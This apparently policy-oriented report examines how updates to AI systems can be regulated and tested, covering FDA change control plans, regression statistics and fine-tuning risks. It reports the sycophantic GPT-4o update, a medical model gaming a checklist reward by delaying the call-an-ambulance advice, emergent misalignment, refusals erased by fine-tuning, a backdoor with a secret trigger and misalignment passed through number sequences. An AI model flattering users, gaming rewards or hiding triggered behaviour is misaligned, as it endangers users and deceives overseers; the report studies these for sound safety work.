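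More radiology AI devices are being cleared with predetermined change control plans. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of FDA records up to April 2026, found 34 devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. On a scale from 0 to 8 for completeness, the plans' public documentation averaged 5, and at least one plan scored 0. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a set level of decline that would trigger retraining. For nine devices, the FDA's database conflicted with the device's own summary, and the researchers had to resolve the conflict by hand.

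These studies describe public information, and the FDA may have more. Manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of the public summaries, so a plan with a low score might still be precise. But a hospital choosing between two products can't tell a precise plan with a poor summary from a vague one.

The manufacturer of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has carried out one such plan, which the FDA authorised along with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated program had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to show that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.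 This is a good model for other plans because the standard was fixed before the developers began to retrain the program.

Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reported another case in August, GE HealthCare's MIM Contour software. "Self-Updating" in the headline is easy to misread, because software with an authorised plan changes itself only if the plan provides for automatic updates.

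Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a missed opportunity and say the barriers have not yet been identified. One barrier is probably the work involved. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that manufacturers have to do a great deal before authorisation, without knowing whether their later changes will reach users any sooner. Manufacturers also can't add a first plan through the special 510(k), a simplified filing for changes to their own devices, and they don't need a plan for changes that they only have to document.

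### A draft plan for a general-purpose assistant

A general-purpose assistant does not meet the first condition for a plan because it has no intended use to limit the changes. The draft below therefore assumes that the gatekeeper has approved the assistant for a list of uses, including explaining medicines to the public. The company rents the foundation model from a developer, can fine-tune it through the developer's service, and gives it a library of medicine leaflets to consult.

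| Planned change | Limits | Tests before release | Can a plan cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh the leaflet library | Current leaflets from named publishers, once a month | Questions whose correct answers have changed, and questions whose answers have not | Yes |
| Refuse fewer questions | Normal doses of ten named non-prescription medicines | Correct answers about those doses, and continued refusal of requests that are still off limits | Yes, if the tests include whole conversations |
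| Fine-tune the model on new examples | The listed uses only, twice a year | A floor for each use, and a ceiling for each dangerous ability on a list | Partly |
| Move to the developer's next model | Only after the company has tested it | All of the above | Only to a small extent |

The library refresh suits advance approval because the company knows what will change and can write down the correct answers beforehand. Suppose a publisher lowers the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. The assistant might still give the old dose, which it learned in training, instead of the one in the new leaflet. A test on questions whose answers have changed would catch this. The limit on publishers matters as much as the test, because without it a company could describe adding a patients' web forum as a refresh.

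The narrower refusal policy loosens a safeguard, which would normally call for a new review. A plan can cover it because the gatekeeper reviews this particular change in advance. Refusing to state the normal dose of a common painkiller makes the assistant less useful and protects almost nobody. But answering is risky if the user wrote about wanting to die three messages earlier. A test of single questions would miss this, so the protocol should include longer conversations and testers who try to get round the refusals.

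Fine-tuning is harder to plan for, because the model may gain abilities that nobody listed. In the FDA's intensive-care example, the manufacturer retrained the alarm to improve its sensitivity and noticed that it could now predict instability. The manufacturer wanted to advertise this, so it had to file, but it could instead have left the prediction out of the product. A company with a chatbot has less control, because users can try anything the model can do. If fine-tuning on laboratory reports also made the assistant better at judging photographs of moles, users might discover this before the company did.

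The ceilings in the draft are a partial answer. An acceptance criterion usually requires a version to do well enough, but under a ceiling, a version that did too well at something like planning a cyberattack would fail and go to the gatekeeper for a full review. Ceilings work only for abilities that somebody thought to test. The company could also give testers a week with each new version to look for things the old one couldn't do. This is worth doing, but nobody can set the passing result in advance, so the gatekeeper would rely on the testers' judgement instead of the plan.

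The plan works worst when the supplier changes the model. The company can't describe the data or training behind the supplier's next model, so half of the modification protocol would be blank. The company can still test the new model and explain how it would switch over. For medical devices, a master file from the supplier might fill some gaps. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that monitoring may also have to cover the foundation model. At present, a PCCP is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses, or unrestricted model replacement", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

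Even a modest plan for a supplier's changes would need a fallback and a pinned version, so the company can keep the old model until the new one passes its tests. Suppose the developer gives 60 days' notice before retiring the old model, and the new one fails. The FDA's target for a 510(k) review is 90 days, so the company couldn't get a new authorisation in time even if it filed on the first day. The company should decide beforehand which features it would switch off, and try to negotiate a longer notice period.

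### Objections to approving changes in advance

Companies may write vague plans. "Improve performance through periodic retraining", for example, could cover almost anything. The FDA can ask for revisions, and if the problems remain it may authorise the device on condition that the manufacturer withdraws the plan. This lets the reviewer approve a good device without accepting a bad plan. Ropes & Gray find it unclear how many changes, and of what types, a plan may contain, and they warn that the FDA's private advice could differ from one manufacturer to another. The EU has a similar gap. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how much detail companies must give about changes they settle in advance. A gatekeeper could test a draft plan by showing two engineers a dozen imaginary updates and asking which ones the plan covers. If they often disagree, the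 plan is too vague.

Another objection is that the company writes the plan, chooses the tests and judges the results itself. This is true, but without a plan the company often decides for itself whether a change needs a filing, and it may do so after seeing the results. With a plan, the FDA has agreed to the tests and the pass marks before anyone knows how the new version will do. The weakness is that nobody outside the company sees the results when it runs the tests. If the company files for some other change, it should summarise the updates it has made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. For an AI model, the gatekeeper could keep some test questions secret and run them itself on a sample of updates. That would take far less work than reviewing every update and would make false reporting risky.

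Many small changes may also add up to a product the FDA would not have authorised. Comparing each version with the original device guards against a slow decline in anything the company measures. It also helps that a competitor using a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised, not one later changed under the plan. The updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later filing.

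Combinations of changes are harder to assess. The manufacturer has to describe the combined effect of all its planned changes in the impact assessment, before making any of them. Five changes can be combined in 31 ways, and testing each change alone and all five together covers only six. This is a good reason for the FDA's advice to keep the list short. It also suggests that a plan for an AI model should expire, perhaps after two years or ten updates, so that the gatekeeper examines the current product before agreeing to more changes.

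## Testing a new version before it replaces the old one

A plan for future changes works only if each new version has to pass good tests. A company also needs good tests for changes outside any plan, to decide whether to file for a new review. The usual tool is a regression test, which checks whether a new version does worse than the old one at something the old one did well. When ordinary software fails a regression test, a programmer can usually find the broken function. Comparing two versions of a language model is harder because the answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the tester has to decide whether a difference is bigger than chance would produce.

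### Running both versions on the same cases

Suppose the company that sells the discharge-letter assistant wants to retrain it to explain new medicines more clearly. It could test the result like this:

1. Before training, the company sets aside a collection of patient records as a frozen test set. Nobody may train on these records or look at them while building the new version.
2. It separates the patients with a new medicine, whose letters should change, from the others, whose letters should stay much the same.
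3. It writes down the acceptance criteria. For example, clinicians must prefer the new explanation in at least 60% of pairs, and the share of letters that leave out a follow-up appointment must not rise by more than half a percentage point.
4. It runs both versions on every record, with the prompt, filters and settings that hospitals use.
5. It applies the criteria and records the result, even if the new version fails.

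Setting the criteria before testing matters even more when there are dozens of measurements, because a few will nearly always improve, and a company that set its criteria afterwards could pick those.

Testing both versions on the same cases can save a lot of work. Balachandran (2026) points out in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that if two versions give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the case can't show which version is better. Experts need to mark only the cases where the versions disagree. The difference between the two error rates also can't be larger than the rate of disagreement. If two versions of a program that reads scans disagree on fewer than 1% of them, testers know without marking any scans that the new version's error rate can't be more than one percentage point higher.

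In Balachandran's experiments with 785 pairs of models, 56% of harmless updates passed without experts marking any cases. When marking was needed, experts typically had to mark 327 cases, compared with 2,906 if the cases were chosen at random. The method is for outputs such as a diagnosis or a category, which either match or don't. Two discharge letters almost never match word for word, so the method would save the company in the example very little marking.

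### How many cases a test needs

By the $3/n$ rule described earlier, showing that a product fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure raises the number needed to about 47,000. Few companies can afford to have experts mark that many tests.

Detecting a change in the failure rate takes a different calculation. If the old version fails at rate $p_1$ and the new one at rate $p_2$, and the tester uses separate cases for each, the number of cases needed per version is about

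$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real change, at 80%.

| Failure rate of old version | Failure rate of new version | Cases per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 13,800 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many test cases. Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number needed. For example, suppose the failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, with 1.5% of all cases failing only in the new version and 0.5% failing only in the old one. About 1,600 shared cases are enough to detect that increase.

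A small test can easily miss a decline that customers notice. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, to make it less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent worse at programming, and Anthropic removed it four days later. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's tests were too narrow to detect the 3% drop in quality. If the share of tasks done correctly fell from 80% to 77%, a test with 300 tasks per version would have had about a one in seven chance of detecting the drop. A reliable test would have needed about 2,900 tasks per version. Anthropic has since promised to run a broader set of tests for every change to the system prompt.

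Broader tests produce more false alarms, about five for every 100 checks at the 5% level. A company could make each check stricter, at 0.05%, but detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would then take about 9,100 cases per version instead of 3,800. Repeating only the checks that raised an alarm, using new cases, usually takes less testing and leaves an average of 0.25 false alarms per 100 original checks. The second test should be larger than the first, because a real decline that each test has an 80% chance of detecting has only a 64% chance of being detected by both.

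### Losses that build up

No test can rule out every tiny decline in performance, so acceptance criteria normally allow a small one. If the limit is one percentage point per update, performance can fall by ten points over ten updates, a problem statisticians call bio-creep. The FDA's remedy, comparing a new version with the last cleared one, also works for AI models if the company keeps a fixed reference version and limits the total decline from that version.

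The reference version has to remain available, and a company that rents its model from another company can't guarantee that. OpenAI, for example, announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o the following month, according to Fortune (2026). A gatekeeper could save the reference version's answers during the first review, but those wouldn't show how it would answer a new question. Requiring the developer to keep a working copy for testing would be better.

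Models can drift in ways nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models gradually began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced the pattern to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The pattern also spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

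The goblins were harmless, but a model could pick up a habit of playing down side effects in the same way. Testers could look for such habits by giving the reference version and the new version the same several thousand prompts, then listing the words and types of advice that are much more common in the new version's answers. The list wouldn't show whether a change was bad, but testers could use it to decide which changes to examine.

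### Checking that a change stayed where it belongs

A company may also need to show that an update changed only what it was supposed to change. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) propose a test for this. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update may affect, such as questions about medicines. Usama and Qadir call this set of inputs a change envelope. The developer also publishes a hash of the declaration so that others can detect any later change to it.

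After training, the developer runs the old and new versions on the same sample of requests. Every changed decision outside the envelope counts as leakage:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{requests outside the envelope that get a different decision}}{\text{all requests outside the envelope}}$$

If the sample is large enough and the leakage low enough, the developer can certify, for example, with 95% confidence that the update changes at most 5% of decisions outside the envelope. The test only compares the two versions, so nobody needs to know the right answers.

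Even an update with no leakage needs at least 149 test requests to certify that leakage is below 2%, in line with the $3/n$ rule. Developers will be tempted to watch the results come in and stop as soon as they look good. In a simulation, recalculating an ordinary 95% bound after every five requests wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the 2% limit, instead of the intended 5%. Usama and Qadir use methods that allow constant checking, which need 172 requests without leakage if the developer has fixed the limit in advance and 451 if it hasn't.

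Most of the updates tested in the study also changed many of the model's decisions outside the subject they were meant to affect. The tests mainly used multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. In one experiment, fine-tuning a version of the open model Qwen2.5 on 2,000 medical questions changed 22% of its decisions on medical questions, but also 10% of its decisions on everything else. An accuracy test would have missed the problem because new right answers slightly outnumbered new wrong ones, raising accuracy outside medicine by about one percentage point. Users who relied on answers that used to be right could still get wrong ones after the update.

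In another experiment, the model was trained to file science and technology news under business. Business was always option C in the training questions, and the model partly learned to choose option C. It then switched to C on many questions unrelated to news.

Anchoring was the most effective remedy. It adds a penalty during training whenever the new version's answers to a sample of ordinary prompts differ from the old version's. With strong anchoring, leakage from the medical update fell from 9.9% to 1.4%. Most anchored updates received a 5% certificate after a few hundred to a few thousand requests, while no ordinary fine-tune of this kind received one. On Qwen2.5, however, anchoring removed part of the improvement in medicine, which was already small.

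A gatekeeper would need to read these certificates carefully. An envelope that covers every possible input has no leakage, so the certificate must state how much of the traffic the envelope covers. An average can also hide a concentrated change, as in one update that had only about 5% leakage overall but changed about 90% of the answers to one type of question. Useful changes outside the envelope also count as leakage. The limits add up across updates, so after 20 updates certified at 5% each, the combined limit is 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

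The method doesn't yet work for open-ended chat. When Usama and Qadir reran an unchanged model with its requests grouped into different-sized batches, 11% to 21% of its chat responses changed in substance. Tiny rounding differences in the calculations can change one word, which can then alter the rest of a long answer. None of the updates earned a certificate for chat. A gatekeeper could still use the method for decisions within a conversation. For the app that advises patients after surgery, a developer might be able to certify that an update rarely changes which patients are told to call the hospital, but not that it keeps the wording the same.

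### Why the next version needs its own test

Because training involves chance, a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next, even if the company repeats the same procedure. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, use the word "recipe" for everything that determines the result apart from chance, including the base model, the data and the settings. They fine-tuned nine models to detect made-up answers, using four amounts of training data, and ran each of the 36 recipes 59 times.

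Researchers scored the detectors on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1, and set the pass mark at 0.70. With one recipe, most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 failed, several of them with scores close to guessing. The average was 0.88, a score almost no run got. Of the 27 recipes with an average above the pass mark, 15 had failure rates above 10%. A failed detector can be hard to notice, because one that never raises an alarm looks the same as a working one with nothing to find.

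Developers rarely publish results from repeated training runs. Choi and colleagues checked the model cards (the descriptions developers publish with their models) for 300 fine-tuned language models. Only three reported results from more than one training run, and none reported how often training failed.

They propose adding a recipe card. Before starting, the developer fixes the pass mark, the highest acceptable failure rate $\varepsilon$, the acceptable chance $\delta$ of wrongly approving a recipe, and the number of runs. It then counts every run, including those it would normally discard, and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. The recipe passes if the bound is no higher than $\varepsilon$. If no run fails, the number of runs needed is at least

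$$N \geq \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)}$$

That means 22 runs when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 10%, 59 when they are 5%, and 459 when they are 1%.

A gatekeeper that tests every version needs a recipe card less, because the test should catch a failed run. The card is most useful when the gatekeeper approves a training procedure or a plan for regular retraining, and so accepts versions that don't exist yet. It also shows whether a company needed ten tries to get one version through. But an outsider can't confirm that the developer counted every run, and a card doesn't apply to new data. BERT-base, a small model, passed all 59 runs on its original data but failed 20 of 29 when Choi and colleagues used the same procedure on dialogue data.

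The 59 runs are fairly quick for small models, taking less than seven minutes for BERT-base and about 2.6 hours for a model with 14 billion weights. Nobody will train a frontier model 59 times, so a gatekeeper for those models has to test each version the developer wants to release.

### AI models as graders

Testing two versions of the discharge-letter assistant on 3,800 records produces 7,600 letters. At five minutes each, clinicians would need more than 600 hours to read them. Companies therefore often have another language model grade the outputs, but the evidence on such graders in medicine is worrying. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that graders were good at noticing added or altered facts but could barely tell a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. In an evaluation of software that advises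 children's doctors, graders passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

Results can depend heavily on the grader's instructions. In an audit of three products that write clinical notes, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the grader confirmed from 9.3% to 79%. High agreement with clinicians is not very reassuring, because if five letters in 100 are unsafe, a grader that passes all 100 still agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time.

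If a grader overlooks the same errors in both versions, its mistakes may partly cancel out in a comparison. They won't cancel out if the new version makes more of those errors, for example by leaving out more facts. The risk grows when a company tries many versions and keeps the one with the best grade, because this favours versions whose errors the grader misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a medical model that was rewarded in training for each item on a checklist. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call an ambulance, and to make up the lost points with extra advice.

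Testers should fix the grader's version and instructions before the test, and treat any update to the grader as a new grader. Clinicians should also check a random sample of the answers that passed, without knowing the grades. When a company has used a grader to choose or train a new version, people who weren't involved in that process should compare the new version with the old one. A gatekeeper therefore shouldn't rely on the developer's own grader for the main evidence for release.

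### Test sets that leak or wear out

A frozen test set loses value if developers train on its questions, even by accident after somebody posts them online. A model that would normally answer 80% of the questions correctly will score about 86% if it has memorised the answers to 30% of them. A gatekeeper can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model does much worse on the new questions, the old ones have probably leaked.

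A test set can become less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody sees the cases. If a company tests 20 equally good versions on the same 500 cases, and each has a true accuracy of 90%, the best score will probably be around 92.5%, provided the versions make unrelated mistakes. The company will then release a version that scored higher only by luck. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a sealed set stops being independent once its results guide revisions, and that rotating the cases doesn't solve this by itself. They suggest either using separate cases for choosing between versions and for deciding on release, or limiting in advance how much developers learn from repeated tests. For instance, a gatekeeper could tell the company only whether its version passed.

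Keeping a test secret makes it harder for a company to fix a product that fails or to challenge a badly written question. Outside researchers can't look for errors in the test, and the public has to trust the gatekeeper. Secrecy is also difficult to maintain, because a gatekeeper that tests a model on the company's own servers reveals its questions the first time it asks them. If clinicians spend 15 minutes writing and checking each replacement case, a new set of 3,800 takes 950 hours. A sensible compromise is to publish a description of the test and some sample questions, use each secret set for a limited number of decisions, and then publish that set too.

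### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the problem got through testing.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

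OpenAI's standard tests of the combined model covered subjects such as mathematics, programming and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it.

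OpenAI also had experts try the model by hand, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, this testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The *New York Times* reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and that employees set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. Employees told the reporters that those users were also more likely to come back every day.

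OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

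On Tuesday, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a fuller account on Friday, it said it would change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy and giving hands-on testing more weight. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It would also let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes.

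The rollback did not fully solve the problem, because the restored version, from late March, was already sycophantic, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. They write that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better than earlier ones at mathematics, science and programming. Testing an update against the March version alone would therefore have missed some of the increase in sycophancy that a comparison with an older version would have shown.

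An outside reviewer that relied on OpenAI's existing tests would probably have approved the update. Apple and the FDA would have had nothing to review, because the update changed a general assistant on OpenAI's own servers. Government testing institutes mostly look for dangers more catastrophic than flattery.

A gatekeeper that tested models against their developers' own published rules would have had a better chance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec had a section on avoiding sycophancy. Anthropic had also developed a suitable test in 2022. A tester can, for example, show the model a poor business plan, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. But the gatekeeper would also have needed a limit on flattery. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler asks what the tests would have shown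 if OpenAI had run them. If the gatekeeper had based its limit on the March version, the April update might have looked only somewhat worse.

The gatekeeper could also have required OpenAI to submit its testers' doubts and explain why it was overruling them. The warning would then have reached somebody who didn't benefit from people using ChatGPT every day. But testers may write less frankly if they know a regulator will read their notes, so the gatekeeper should also have a few experienced testers of its own try each major update.

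## Dealing with fine-tuning by other companies and users

OpenAI made the April 2025 update itself, so it could test the new version and withdraw it. But other companies and individuals also train models further, and the original developer may never see the results. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, that were derived from four small open ones. A gatekeeper that had approved the four originals would have to decide whether its approval covered any of the others. The approval shouldn't carry over by default, because even well-meant fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training.

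### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether models still refuse after fine-tuning. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows how many got a 5.

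| Model | Training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Deliberately harmful data did far more damage than harmless data. Fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Harmless data weakened refusals unevenly. Those about malware and fraud, for instance, weakened more than most, so an average could hide a serious problem in one area.

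These models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes two versions of Llama 3 whose safety training initially blocked every harmful request in the test. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples let 59.6% of the requests succeed with one version and 85.7% with the other. The models' other skills declined much less. A company that checked only whether its fine-tuned model still did its job would probably not notice that the model refused far fewer harmful requests.

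Several defences reduce the loss of safety from fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data, which cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to about 20%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. *DataShield* (2026) proposes scoring each training example by how far it pushes the model's internal state towards complying with requests. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were safer on several tests than they had been before fine-tuning. SafeLoRA is applied after training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes it as correcting weight changes that stray too far from a set of directions associated with safe behaviour.

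A developer can build such defences into its own fine-tuning service, but somebody who trains an open model at home can leave them out. The defences may also harm honest users, since a filter could remove the examples a company most wanted its model to learn from.

### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in areas unrelated to the training data, which is harder to test for than lost refusals. Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe this effect, which they first reported in early 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also told users that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice in reply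 to innocent questions. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the later GPT-4.1, the share was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. They therefore suspect that the model learns the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content. Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, with misalignment rates of up to 40%.

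The model trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so it could pass a test like Qi and colleagues' and still give malicious advice in reply to a harmless question. The effect was stronger when a question was formatted like the training data, so testers should put some ordinary questions in the customer's training format. They also need a wide range of questions, because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the misalignment varies a great deal from one question to another.

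Most of this research used data that was at least partly artificial, and much of that data was deliberately bad. A company that trains a model on its own letters to customers may never see similar results, but it may not know how much bad advice those letters contain.

### Who becomes responsible in the EU

EU law has separate rules for modified AI systems and modified general-purpose models. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still give the new provider technical documentation, warn it about known limitations and failures, and allow it access for testing.

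The original provider does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms of service might be enough. The new provider would then be fully responsible for the system while having much less information about it than the original provider.

A company can become a provider without fine-tuning a model. In an example from CERRE, a company rents a general-purpose system, sends it job descriptions and CVs with a prompt template, and gets back ranked shortlists. This makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. Its status is less clear if it gives all its staff a general assistant and people in the personnel department start using it to compare candidates. CERRE also considers an assistant that takes on high-risk work by itself, without anyone having deployed it for that purpose, and finds Article 25 poorly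 suited to such cases.

The Act doesn't settle who is responsible when somebody fine-tunes a general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission tried to fill this gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes this threshold as an indicative criterion for whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

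One-third is a very high threshold. To reach it with a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a company would have to fine-tune the model on about 5 trillion. In the Llama 3 experiment, 100 examples were enough to wreck the model's refusals, so computing power is as poor a guide here as it is for a developer's own updates.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, however. Anyone who crosses it has to document only their changes and the new training data. Extending that duty to every small fine-tune would create a lot of paperwork without testing whether any model still refuses what the original refused. It would be better to require anyone who offers a fine-tuned model to the public to repeat the original's safety tests, however little computing power the training took. At present, a company that fine-tunes a model to act as a companion for lonely people probably falls outside both EU rules,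 because its purpose isn't on the high-risk list and its training run is tiny.

### Places where somebody could check

Many people who customise a model depend on another company to train it, host it or bring it to users. Any of these companies could run a release gate.

| Company | What it can examine | What it can do | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a fine-tuning service | The training data, and the model before and after | Reject the data, add safeguards, withhold the new model | What the customer's finished product will do |
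| Model-hosting site | The weights and the uploader's description | Refuse, restrict or remove the model | The training data, unless the uploader shares it |
| Store of customised assistants | The assistant's instructions, files and connections | Refuse or remove the assistant, or improve the model behind it | What connected outside services do with users' data |

The fine-tuning service is in the best position to catch harmful training data. OpenAI was screening customers' data in 2023, but its screening flagged none of the 100 plainly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. GPT-4, used as a judge, classified all 100 as harmful, so better screening was possible at the time. Such screening requires the service to inspect its customers' data, which may be confidential.

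Screening fine-tuning data is of little use when the data looks innocent. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that the harmless examples that weaken a model's refusals can evade toxicity detectors entirely, because they contain nothing toxic. In an experiment described in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers and removed any that included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned, even though a human reviewer would have seen only lists of numbers.

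Testing the finished model is more promising. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after fine-tuning on the Alpaca data, or from one to 53 in a test with 330 requests. A service could hardly miss such an increase, and could run the test automatically before handing over the model. It should test every customer's model separately, because results vary between training runs even with the same procedure. Choi and colleagues note that without such a test, a customer who supplies only training data may not discover a failed run before deployment.

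A determined customer can still fine-tune a model to hide harmful behavior from ordinary tests. Qi and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, slightly less often than some unmodified models in the study, but to 63.3% when the requests included the phrase. Because the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can at least watch for this behavior later and shut the model down.

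Hosting sites began with much weaker controls. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher made in 2022 by fine-tuning an open model on posts from a notoriously racist and abusive forum. A chatbot running the model posted more than 30,000 messages on the forum. Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it with one click. Hugging Face had no content policy covering the model. Three days later, its chief executive criticised the model but suggested it could stay online with more warnings and without the easy demonstration page. Staff eventually blocked it completely.

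Hugging Face has since written a content policy. By August 2023 it restricted, among other things, models that promote hate speech, generate malicious code or involve sexual content without the consent of the people shown. The site mostly moderates models after publication. At the time, Gorwa and Veale observed that anyone could open an account on such a site and upload a powerful model with virtually no policy constraints.

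They suggest that a site could judge a model by what its maker intended, by how people have actually misused it, or by what it might be used for. Intention is the easiest to judge, since the site can read the model's title and description. But a company that accidentally removes a model's refusals intends no harm, so its description will look harmless. Descriptions also leave out a lot. Only about half of the 100 most downloaded fine-tuned language models in Choi and colleagues' survey had a model card with any test results.

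A hosting site has the weights, so it could test every upload without the maker's cooperation. It could run the same few hundred requests on the new model and its original, and publish both results on the download page. This would be cheap for small models and more useful than banning unsafe ones, because researchers have good reasons to study them, and a hospital looking for a safe model could quickly see how the new model differs from the original.

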